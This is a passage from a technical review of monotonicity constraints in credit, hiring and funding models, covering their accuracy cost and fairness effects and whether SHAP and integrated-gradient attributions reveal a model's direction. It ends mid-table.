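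Overlap between features may also explain a result in Chen and Zhang's own study of law students, which used more features than Wang and Gupta's, including first-year and cumulative law school grades. An additive neural network penalised higher first-year grades, which Chen and Zhang consider unfair to students who did well that year. They note only that the effect was small. But a negative effect makes sense, because if two students have the same overall average, the one with the better first year did worse afterwards. The prediction may therefore be sound even though it breaks the rule that better grades should not count against a student. A monotonicity constraint removed the penalty, and the error rate went from 8.9 to 8.8 per cent.

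### How developers impose a constraint

In an additive model, the developer can constrain each feature's curve separately, because no other feature can change its direction. Wang and Gupta build each curve from 20 points joined by straight lines, spaced so that roughly equal numbers of people lie between neighbouring points. Training adjusts the heights of the points a little at a time to improve the fit. If the heights fall anywhere from left to right after an adjustment, the program replaces them with the nearest set of heights that never falls. For example, heights of 1, 3, 2 and 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Because straight lines join the points, the curve cannot fall between them either.

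*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes the two restrictions that keep boosted trees monotonic in the most widely used programs. Each tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a value to each final group. Suppose the model predicts default, and the program considers the question "more than two late payments?" Under one restriction, the program discards the question if the "yes" group would get a lower predicted risk than the "no" group.

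That is not enough, because later questions divide each group further. If the "no" group starts at 0.10 and the "yes" group at 0.30, a later question about income could produce a subgroup at 0.35 on the "no" side and one at 0.15 on the "yes" side. So the program also sets a bound between the two values, say at 0.20. Later subgroups on the "no" side must stay at or below it, and those on the "yes" side at or above it. Every tree is then monotone in late payments, and so is their sum. XGBoost and LightGBM work this way, while CatBoost also adjusts the values after each new tree.

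For neural networks, developers often use a penalty. Chen and Ye's model gives each feature its own small network. They add to the usual training error the quantity

$$\lambda \sum_j \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial f_i(x_j)}{\partial x}\right)^2,$$

where the *x*ⱼ are evenly spaced values of feature *i*. An upward slope costs nothing, however steep. A slope of −0.2 at one of these values costs 0.04λ. Training starts with λ at zero, which means no penalty. If the resulting curve slopes downwards anywhere on the grid, the developer raises λ and trains the model again, and repeats this until the penalty term vanishes.

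An ordinary neural network is harder to constrain because the slope for one feature can depend on all the others, and there are too many combinations to check one by one. The earlier method that Chen and Ye adapted penalises bad slopes at 1,024 random points in each round, then uses an optimisation program to search for the lowest slope anywhere. The search is essential because the penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Chen and Ye's grid has a milder version of this weakness, since it could miss a narrow dip between two grid points if the curve is not smooth enough.

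*PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021) also penalises slopes. On three datasets, its networks predicted better on test data than lattice models, which interpolate between values on a grid, and conformed to the required shapes about as well.

### What constraints cost in accuracy

Wang and Gupta compared additive models trained with and without constraints. In the credit data, they required that paying sooner never raise the predicted risk. In the funding data, they required that neither greater poverty nor more students reached lower the score. The constraints removed the violations, and accuracy hardly changed in most cases:

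| Data | Model | Constraints | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, 2 features (accuracy) | Additive | 0 | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| | Additive | 2 | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| | Neural network | 0 | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| | Boosted trees | 0 | 95.04% | 94.80% |
| Credit, 2 features (accuracy) | Additive | 0 | 82.07% | 81.55% |
| | Additive | 1 | 82.06% | 81.60% |
| Credit, 24 features (accuracy) | Additive | 0 | 82.44% | 82.02% |
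| | Additive | 6 | 82.35% | 80.86% |
| Funding, 2 features (AUC) | Additive | 0 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| | Additive | 2 | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| Funding, 28 features (AUC) | Additive | 0 | 0.752 | 0.746 |
| | Additive | 2 | 0.751 | 0.746 |

Some of these comparisons are weak evidence that constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. The law school models barely beat a prediction that everyone passes, and the two-feature funding models barely beat guessing, so neither had much accuracy to lose. The 28-feature funding model is a better test, and constraining it caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

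The exception is the credit model with 24 features, whose test accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent. On a test set of 6,000 customers, that is about 70 more mistakes. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance, because accuracy on the training data fell by only 0.09 points. They may be right, but a single split of the data isn't enough to tell, and later studies of the same customers had mixed results. When Chen and Ye constrained the six repayment features of their additive neural network, its AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.792. Koklev constrained nine features in boosted trees and found a loss of about one per cent in AUC, which was too consistent to be chance.

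Koklev's benchmark is the most systematic test. It covers five public credit datasets and three programs for boosted trees, and compares models with and without constraints on the same people, with the same search for good settings. The "price of monotonicity" is the percentage of AUC lost:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{monotone}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%.$$

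Koklev also calculated how much the constraints worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for none). Ranges in the table are across the three programs, and a negative value means that the constraints helped.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% |
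| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% |

On the two largest datasets, constraints barely reduce predictive performance. The loss is largest for the Polish companies, and AUC understates it. Only 4.7 per cent of these companies went bankrupt, and on a measure focused on identifying them, the constrained models did 14 to 16 per cent worse. Koklev suspects that the cause is the number of constraints relative to the amount of data, but with only five datasets this remains a guess.

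As a control, Koklev trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC was 8.6 per cent, against 0.9 per cent with the intended constraints. On Give Me Some Credit it was 21.2 per cent against 0.2 per cent. This shows that the constraints do restrict the models, and that the small losses with the intended constraints are not just a sign that the constrained features hardly matter. On the Polish companies dataset, though, the loss with reversed constraints was only 1.6 times the loss with the intended ones. Koklev thinks this dataset is hard to constrain in any direction, but some of the 41 intended directions could also be wrong.

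The control tests whether a constraint's direction agrees with the data, but a correct norm may disagree with them. If the outcomes had been prejudiced ratings, as in the résumé example, a fair constraint could have looked like one of Koklev's reversed ones. Koklev also left ambiguous features unconstrained and checked the chosen directions against the training data, so the small losses in accuracy apply to rules that the data mostly support already. An employer who wants to override a strong bias in past ratings would probably lose more measured accuracy, but that loss would not be a reason to drop the rule.

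### What constraints do for groups

The national funding agency described earlier favoured richer schools within each state, yet it met a standard that Wang and Gupta call one-sided statistical parity. If group *k* is poorer than group *j*, the average score of *k* must be at least as high as that of *j*. Conversely, a monotone model can fail this standard. Suppose a college admissions model always gives a poorer student five points more than a richer student who spends the same time on activities outside class:

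| Hours of activities | Richer students | Poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 30% of the group, score 20 | 70% of the group, score 25 |
| Many | 70% of the group, score 80 | 30% of the group, score 85 |
| Average score | 62 | 43 |

Poorer students do better in both rows but worse on average, because fewer of them have time for many activities. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Wang and Gupta construct a similar case with four levels of poverty. So no monotonicity rule can guarantee parity by itself, unless the groups are alike in their other features.

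It can limit the gap, however. Let *p*ⱼ(*x*) and *p*ₖ(*x*) be the shares of each group with other features *x*, and let *C* be the largest value of *p*ⱼ(*x*)/*p*ₖ(*x*). If scores are never negative,

$$E[f \mid j] = \sum_x f(x,j)\,p_j(x) \;\le\; \sum_x f(x,k)\,p_j(x) \;\le\; C\sum_x f(x,k)\,p_k(x) = C\,E[f \mid k].$$

The first inequality is the monotonicity rule. Giving richer students the higher scores of poorer students with the same activities raises the richer group's average in the example from 62 to 67. The second inequality holds because *p*ⱼ(*x*) is never more than *C* times *p*ₖ(*x*). In the example *C* is 70/30, or about 2.3, so the richer group's true average of 62 is well below the limit of about 2.3 times 43, or 100. The bound is tight only for similar groups, where there is least to worry about.

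For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta prove a bound on the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid j)}{P(\text{accept} \mid k)} \;\le\; \frac{p_j(x)}{p_k(x)} \cdot \frac{p_k(x \mid \text{accept})}{p_j(x \mid \text{accept})}.$$

This bound holds for every *x* that occurs among the accepted members of both groups, so one can choose the *x* that gives the lowest limit. A similar bound covers equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who would succeed. Both bounds use information about who was accepted, and anyone with this information could usually measure the acceptance rates directly.

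Wang and Gupta also ask whether imposing monotonicity can make group differences worse. They prove that replacing a finished model with the closest monotone one never increases the average parity violation between neighbouring groups, which depends only on the gap between the two groups at the extremes. This guarantee doesn't extend to groups in the middle, and in one example the largest violation grows from 0.85 to 1.2. The proof also doesn't cover training a new model under constraints, as Wang and Gupta do in their experiments, because that can produce a different model from correcting a finished one.

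Constraints reduced the violations in the experiments. Wang and Gupta measured the largest gap in favour of richer schools between any two of the four poverty levels in the funding data. Constraints cut the gap in selection rates from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28. The equal opportunity gap fell from 0.71 to 0.04 points with two features, but only from 0.40 to 0.33 with 28. Wang and Gupta think constraints help less with more features because the groups then differ in more ways. All these gaps were below one percentage point even without constraints, so the experiment is weak evidence of what constraints would do where groups differ widely.

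Parity doesn't guarantee monotonicity even when the groups are alike in their other features. If men and women had the same range of heights, a sports team could accept every man above the median and every woman below it, and still satisfy parity. A monotone model also stays monotone whoever applies, whereas parity can disappear when the applicants change.

### What constraints leave untouched

Training on biased labels can produce a model that is monotone in experience but still penalises age. Suppose the employer in the résumé example constrains years of experience, but the model also receives the year of graduation. Because the old ratings are lower for older candidates, the model fits those ratings better if it penalises an early graduation year. Wang and Gupta acknowledge this problem with proxies, which also affects group measures of fairness. The employer could also constrain or remove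 the graduation year, but the model might then penalise other signs of age, such as knowledge of outdated software.

Constraints also tend to flatten a curve where the data slope the wrong way. In Chen and Ye's constrained model of the Taiwan data, the predicted risk rises until a customer is two months late in September and then stays almost level. Falling further behind no longer lowers the predicted risk, but a customer eight months late is rated nearly the same as one two months late. Chen and Ye call this undoubtedly incorrect, though it may not matter to a lender who already considers two months a serious warning.

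Finally, a model can satisfy the rule on every feature and still reward bad behaviour if one action changes two features at once. The Give Me Some Credit data count late payments separately by length: 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 days or more. Chen and Ye's unconstrained model appeared to satisfy the rule on each count, since more late payments of any length raised the predicted risk. But it gave more weight to a payment 30 to 59 days late than to one 60 to 89 days late, so a borrower already 30 days late could get a better score by waiting another month to pay, which moved the debt into the next count. Chen and Ye removed this incentive with a further constraint that ranks the counts by length, and the AUC stayed at 0.800.

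## Why the sign of an attribution does not show which way the model moves

A developer who has not constrained a model still needs to know whether it penalises anyone for a good attribute, and the sign of an attribution does not show this. The usual reading, given in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), is that the size of a Shapley value reflects how much a feature influences the prediction and the sign indicates the direction of that influence. This is right if "influence" means the feature's contribution relative to a baseline. But it does not follow that a feature with a negative attribution lowers the score when it rises, as many readers will conclude.

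### One feature, two baselines

Suppose an employer's model uses only years of experience. It gives a score of 0.20 for no experience, 0.40 for 3 years, 0.80 for 10 years and 0.70 for 20 years. The model breaks the norm that more experience must not lower the score, because a candidate with 20 years scores less than one with 10. As the only feature, experience gets the whole gap between the candidate's score and the baseline's:

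| Candidate | Score | Attribution, baseline 0 years | Attribution, baseline 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 10 years | 0.80 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 20 years | 0.70 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

For the candidate with 20 years of experience, the attribution shows the penalty only when it is computed against the second baseline. The candidate with 3 years gets −0.40 against the same baseline, although more experience would raise this candidate's score. That attribution is negative because 3 years is less than the baseline's 10. A negative attribution can therefore just mean that the value is below the baseline, so it is not a violation by itself.

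A reader who knows the baseline can correct for this by dividing the attribution by the candidate's difference from the baseline. For the candidate with 3 years, −0.40 divided by −7 years is about +0.06 per year. For the candidate with 20 years, −0.10 divided by 10 years is −0.01 per year. A negative result proves that the score falls somewhere between the baseline and the candidate, but a positive result does not rule out such a fall. With a beginner as the baseline, the candidate with 20 years gets +0.50 over 20 years, or +0.025 per year, which averages the rise up to 10 years with the fall after it.

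The correction can also fail when the baseline is a population. Suppose a monotone model gives each candidate a score of 0.01 × years², where years is their experience, and half the reference population has no experience while the other half has 10 years. The average score is 0.50 and the average experience is 5 years. A candidate with 6 years scores 0.36, so experience gets an attribution of −0.14, even though the candidate has more experience than average and more experience never lowers the score.

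Lenders face the same problem. *Do not explain without context* (2021) computes SHAP values for one credit applicant against three reference groups: all applicants, those who defaulted and those who repaid. When the reference group is all applicants or those who repaid, monthly income is the most important feature, and it lowers the applicant's predicted chance of repaying. The most likely reason is that the applicant earns less than most people in those groups, but the attribution alone doesn't rule out that the model penalises higher income.

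In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) describe two refused applicants with similar Shapley values. To be accepted, one would have to lower the most important feature and the other to raise it. Albini and colleagues propose comparing each applicant with similar people the model accepts, and adding an arrow from the applicant's value towards that group's average. If the employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 0.75, the comparison group for the candidate with 20 years of experience could be people with about 10. The attribution would be negative and the arrow would point towards less experience, so the violation would be easy to see.

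### When the attribution is zero

With more than one feature, an attribution can be zero even though the model penalises the person. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, analyse a small regression tree with two yes-or-no features. If the features were a professional licence and a degree, its scores would be:

| | No degree | Degree |
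|---|---|---|
| No licence | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Licence | 1 | 1 |

A candidate with both a degree and a licence scores 1, but would score 1.5 without the licence. The degree makes no difference to anyone who has a licence. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, the licence gets a SHAP value of 0 and the degree gets +0.25. Revealing the licence first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after the degree lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out when SHAP averages them.

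Some features don't move a model's output in a single direction. *φ-Table* (2025) used artificial data in which the role of every feature was known, picked the features with the largest SHAP values, and fitted a linear model to see whether each had a clear direction. The linear model got the sign right for every feature that had one direction, but many of the features that SHAP ranked as important had no clear direction. So a large attribution is not evidence that a feature consistently helps or hurts.

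### A theorem about what users can infer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of methods and models, no way of reading the attributions, however clever, is guaranteed to show which way the model moves better than guessing would.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first, completeness, is the adding-up property used above, here with the average score of a reference population as the baseline's score:

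$$\sum_i \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - E[f(X')].$$

The second is linearity: if a model is the sum of several simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features regardless of what else is known about the person. For an additive model with a curve *f*ᵢ for each feature, both methods give

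$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X'_i)].$$

Each feature is then in the same position as experience in the one-feature example.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attributions for one applicant and must choose between two claims about the model near that applicant, for example that the score rises with experience or that it falls. The user can apply any rule, including a randomized one. Sensitivity is the probability of concluding that the score falls when it does, and specificity is the probability of concluding that it rises when it does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each for the model on which the rule performs worst.

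A user who ignores the attributions and reports a fall with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat this:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

This requires a class of models rich enough that, roughly, a model's behavior near the applicant does not restrict its behavior further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

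The proof changes the model far from the applicant until the attribution takes whatever value is wanted. Compare the employer's model with another one that rises steadily:

| Years of experience | Employer's model | Steadily rising model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 0.71 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.725 |

A candidate with 20 years of experience gets the same score from both models and the same attribution of +0.50 relative to a beginner. But one more year lowers the score in the first model and raises it in the second. A user who sees only the score and the attribution can't tell the two models apart, so any rule for guessing the direction that does better than chance on one model does worse than chance on the other.

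The attribution can be changed just as easily to other values without changing either model near 20 years. If both models gave beginners a score of 0.90 instead of 0.20, the attribution would be −0.20 in both. With several features, each feature's curve can be changed separately in the same way. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, because otherwise changing its score would also change the model's behaviour there.

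### How often the sign is wrong

To cover models that were not built to mislead, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider simple polynomials. They show that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, meaning that it is positive where the score falls as the feature rises, or negative where the score rises.

Both ends of the range appear in scores of the form *x*² + *bx*, if people's values of *x* are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the baseline is 0:

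| Score | Attribution is positive | Score rises with *x* | Wrong sign | Wrong after dividing by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | everywhere except at 0 | above 0 | 50% | 0% |
| *x*² + *x* | above 0 | above −0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| *x*² + 2*x* | above 0 | everywhere | 50% | 0% |

The last score is monotone, and its attributions have the wrong sign for half the people only because half are below the baseline, like the candidate with 3 years of experience. A user who divides each attribution by the distance from the baseline, as above, makes no mistakes with the first and last scores. Dividing doesn't help with the middle score, because that score falls and then rises again between −1 and the baseline.

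The range of 25 to 50 per cent also depends on the baseline, which the proof assumes averages zero. With a baseline of −1, the last score would have no wrong signs. The figures are therefore a better measure of the risk of reading the sign without the baseline than of how often a careful user would go wrong.

### Experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on recourse, the practical task of finding what a person could change to get a better result. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten neural networks on each, and explained the predictions for 20 examples. They used the attributions to predict in which direction a feature should change to improve the output, and found the correct direction by changing the feature and running the network again.

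They plotted each method's correct detections against its false ones at every possible cut-off. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and SHAP and integrated gradients often did little or no better than guessing. Gradients, which are the model's slopes at the person's own values, tended to do better, as did LIME, though neither was reliable everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients or LIME, because their numbers need not add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

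Gradients and LIME describe the model near the person, which should make them better at this task, but a slope may hold only over a very short distance. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an invented example of a lender's model that refuses an applicant with three existing loans. The model would approve the applicant with two loans, refuse with one and approve with none, so no single sign can describe how the decision depends on the number of loans. Plain gradients, like integrated gradients, also don't work for decision trees.

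### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case. A user with no further knowledge of the model can't rely on an attribution to reveal the local direction, but attributions may still be better than guessing for a typical credit model. The experiments suggest that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks, though they don't show how often it occurs in the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

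The theorem doesn't apply to models that are known to be monotone in the feature. The proof uses one model that rises near the applicant and another that falls there, and a class of models that never fall excludes the second. It also excludes some of the changes the proof makes far from the applicant. For example, a monotone model that gives 0.70 for 20 years could not give a beginner 0.90. This exception is of limited use to someone who wants to learn the direction from the attribution, because they must already know the direction for it to apply. If a lender constrains only income and payment history, the theorem can still apply to unconstrained features, such as the size of the loan.

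The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the baseline average, so a user who knows that difference can recover the weight exactly. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley either, but this method can suggest violations that aren't in the model, as in the earlier example of the score 100*x* + *y*.

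The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does contain a result of that kind, a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

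### Simpler models

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how simple a model must be for an explanation to reveal anything about it. They start with all the models in some class that give the applicant the same score, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random sample of other people, it rules out at least one set of predictions that was possible before. If it never does, the user learns nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

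By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of the remaining people in tiny groups of their own, and so change their scores without affecting the applicant's SHAP values. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models made of such trees, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in those models. A tree of limited depth can form only a limited number of groups, and SHAP becomes informative.

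Gradients are likewise informative for linear models, but not for models that may have tiny wiggles, because the slope at one point could belong to a wiggle. They are informative again if the model's slopes are limited in size and can't change too quickly.

Being informative is a low bar, however, because an explanation only has to rule out even one pattern of predictions to meet it. The employer's four scores could come from a two-level tree that splits candidates first at 5 years of experience and then at 1 or 15 years. Experience would still get +0.50 for a candidate with 20 years compared with a beginner. Limits on depth also mean little for large ensembles, because a single tree equivalent to the sum of 500 six-level trees can need up to 3,000 levels.

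### Looking at many attributions

Developers often plot the SHAP values of many people against a feature and check whether the points rise. This check would have worked in the one-feature example, because the attributions for 10 and 20 years, +0.60 and +0.50, differ by as much as the scores do. It works for any additive model, but it can fail when features interact.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and the values for other patients rise to about zero at 53. These values do not establish that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older, though the doctor may conclude that it would. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's predicted risk falls if age alone increases,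 even though the SHAP values for age rise among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. This can happen because a change in age may also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age does not show those.

A small calculation shows how. Take the score

40 + 3 × years + 50 × licence − 4 × years × licence.

Each year of experience adds three points for candidates without a licence and costs licensed candidates one. With an unlicensed beginner as the baseline, baseline Shapley gives two licensed candidates these attributions:

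| | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 85 | 80 |
| Attribution of experience | +5 | +10 |
| Attribution of licence | +40 | +30 |

The attribution of experience is positive and doubles as experience grows, even though the score falls. The penalty appears only in the attribution of the licence, where nobody checking the norm on experience would look for it. Dividing the attribution of experience by the distance from the baseline doesn't help, since the result is +1 per year for both candidates. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions.

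Günther and colleagues propose that providers issue an "explanation card" with each explanation, stating which conclusions a reader can safely draw. For SHAP, the card plots the SHAP values for similar patients and adds two lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction when age alone varies. If the lines are close together, the trend in the plot roughly matches how the model's prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the doctor should not infer from the plot whether the prediction rises or falls with age. To draw the lines, the provider must change each patient's age and rerun the model, so the evidence about direction comes from these reruns and not from the SHAP values.

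## Explaining a monotone model: what baseline Shapley and integrated gradients preserve

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply when the user already knows that a model is monotone. Suppose a lender trains its model under monotonicity constraints, so that one more late payment can never lower a borrower's predicted risk of default. The lender still has to explain its predictions, but baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can both produce false alarms, in different situations.

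### Sharing a bill

Economists studied a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They asked how to divide a bill among customers who order different amounts when the total cost depends on all the orders together. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995; journal version 1999) compares rules for doing this. One of its requirements is demand monotonicity, which means that a customer who orders more, while everyone else orders the same, must not pay less. Without this requirement, customers could sometimes cut their own bills by ordering more, and the others would pay the difference.

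Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended bill-sharing to attribution. A bill starts from zero and only grows with the orders, but an attribution can start from any baseline, and the function can fall as well as rise. In their example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is quantity times price times exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both attribute about 8.6 of the 86 increase to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

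All three shares are positive, as they should be. Sun and Sundararajan require that if a function never falls as a feature rises, and the feature is above its baseline, the feature's attribution is not negative. Any method that adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the person meets this requirement, as long as no feature reverses direction along the path. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both work this way, although baseline Shapley averages over several paths.

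Sun and Sundararajan also prove that the two methods agree on every input and baseline exactly when the function is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and products in which no feature is repeated. The firm's spending has this form, as do the earlier licence model and every additive model.

Sundararajan and Najmi brought demand monotonicity into machine learning in 2020. They proved that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies it along with four other conditions and some technical ones. The four conditions are that the method is linear, gives zero to features the model ignores, treats interchangeable features alike, and does not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. They rewrote each attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems so that they could reuse the economists' result. They first shifted and flipped the features so that the baseline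 was zero and no value was negative. Then they added a linear function steep enough that its sum with the model increased in every feature, and subtracted that function's attributions from the result.

If a condition called proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the conditions. Proportionality requires each feature's share to be proportional to its size when the baseline is zero and only the sum of the features matters. Suppose two customers use five hours and one hour, and their joint bill is the cube of the total hours, which is 216. Integrated gradients divides the bill into 180 and 36, so both customers pay 36 an hour. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, so the larger customer pays 34 an hour and the smaller one pays 46, although the hours are interchangeable.

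### Four requirements for explaining late payments

Chen sets out four requirements for explaining a monotone model. In this example, *f* is a borrower's predicted risk of default, a "long delay" is a payment more than two months overdue, and a "short delay" is a payment one to two months overdue. The model obeys the norm, so another delay of either kind never lowers the predicted risk. *A*ᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*.

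Demand individual monotonicity is the economists' condition. One more long delay, with everything else unchanged, must not reduce the attribution of long delays:

$$A_i(x_i + c,\; x_{\text{rest}}) \ge A_i(x_i,\; x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

Average individual monotonicity is weaker and concerns only the sign. If none of the borrower's values is below the baseline, the attribution of delays must not be negative:

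$$A_i(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ge x'.$$

The remaining requirements compare two features. A long delay is more serious than a short one, so the lender may also want the model to raise the risk at least as much for an extra long delay as for an extra short one:

$$f(x_{\text{long}},\, x_{\text{short}} + c,\, x_{\text{rest}}) \le f(x_{\text{long}} + c,\, x_{\text{short}},\, x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } c > 0.$$

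Chen calls this strong pairwise monotonicity. Chen and Ye used this kind of constraint to remove the incentive to pay even later. A weak version requires the inequality only when the two counts are equal. It suits cases like admission to a science degree. Mathematics matters more than verbal skill for a student who is equally good at both, but a student who excels at mathematics and writes very poorly may gain more from improving their writing.

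If the model obeys the strong rule, its explanation should not suggest the opposite. Average strong pairwise monotonicity therefore requires long delays to get at least as much attribution per payment as short ones:

$$\frac{A_{\text{long}}}{x_{\text{long}} - x'_{\text{long}}} \ge \frac{A_{\text{short}}}{x_{\text{short}} - x'_{\text{short}}}.$$

Average weak pairwise monotonicity requires this of models that obey the weak rule, and only for borrowers who have the same number of each.

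| Requirement on the explanation | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Demand individual monotonicity | Yes | No |
| Average individual monotonicity | Yes | Yes |
| Average weak pairwise monotonicity | Yes, with equal baselines | Yes, with equal baselines |
| Average strong pairwise monotonicity | No | Yes |

Both methods give the same attributions for an additive model, so they both satisfy all four requirements. This is a practical argument for the constrained additive models that Wang and Gupta used.

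"Equal baselines" means that the two features being compared have the same baseline value. Chen shows why this matters with the score 4.5*m* − *m*² + 4*v* − *v*², where *m* (mathematics) and *v* (verbal skill) run from 0 to 2. For a student with 2 in both and a baseline of zero, mathematics gets 5 and verbal skill gets 4. If the baseline for mathematics is 1 instead, mathematics gets 1.5 for being one point above its baseline and verbal skill gets 4 for being two points above, so verbal skill seems more important per point. A university that uses its average admitted student as the baseline can easily get this result, since admitted students are already good at mathematics.

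### Two short proofs

To prove that baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, suppose feature *i* rises by *c*. Take any group *S* of the other features, and write *g*(*x*ᵢ) for the model's output when the features in *S* have the person's values, feature *i* has the value *x*ᵢ, and the rest have their baseline values. Feature *i* used to add *g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*′ᵢ) to this group and now adds *g*(*x*ᵢ + *c*) − *g*(*x*′ᵢ). The change is

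$$\bigl[g(x_i + c) - g(x'_i)\bigr] - \bigl[g(x_i) - g(x'_i)\bigr] = g(x_i + c) - g(x_i) \ge 0,$$

because the model is monotone and the two made-up people differ only in feature *i*. The Shapley value averages these changes with positive weights, so it cannot fall either. The sign requirement follows. A feature at its baseline value adds nothing to any group and gets zero, and raising it from there cannot bring its attribution below zero.

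For integrated gradients, the formula itself proves average individual monotonicity:

$$IG_i = \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)}_{\ge 0} \int_0^1 \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}_{\ge 0}\, d\alpha \;\ge\; 0.$$

The same formula explains the strong pairwise result. Dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline leaves the integral, which is the average slope along the line. If the slope for long delays is at least as steep as the slope for short delays everywhere on the line, then its average is at least as steep too.

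A developer can use these results to tell when an explanation proves that a model is not monotone. If a borrower has more late payments than the baseline and either method gives late payments a negative attribution, the model must violate monotonicity in late payments somewhere between the baseline and the borrower. A drop in this attribution when only late payments increase also proves a violation under baseline Shapley, but not under integrated gradients. An explanation that shows neither sign doesn't prove that the model is monotone. In a credit-scoring network, for example, Chen found that the baseline Shapley attribution for late payments rose while the predicted risk fell.

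The sign guarantee requires a single baseline. The common version of SHAP averages baseline Shapley over a reference population, and some members of that population may have higher values than the person being explained. This is why, in an earlier example, a candidate with six years of experience, more than the average, got an attribution of −0.14 for experience. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that demand monotonicity still holds after averaging, so each further year would still raise that candidate's attribution. Conditional Shapley guarantees neither the sign nor demand monotonicity.

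### More experience, less credit

Friedman and Moulin's counterexample for the method that became integrated gradients, which Chen reuses, has the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 x_2}{x_1 + x_2}.$$

Suppose this is a job candidate's score, where *x*₁ measures experience and *x*₂ measures training. Neither raises the score without the other, and the score never falls as either rises. The baseline sets both to zero, which gives a score of zero.

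| Experience, training | Score | Integrated gradients: experience | Integrated gradients: training | Baseline Shapley: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
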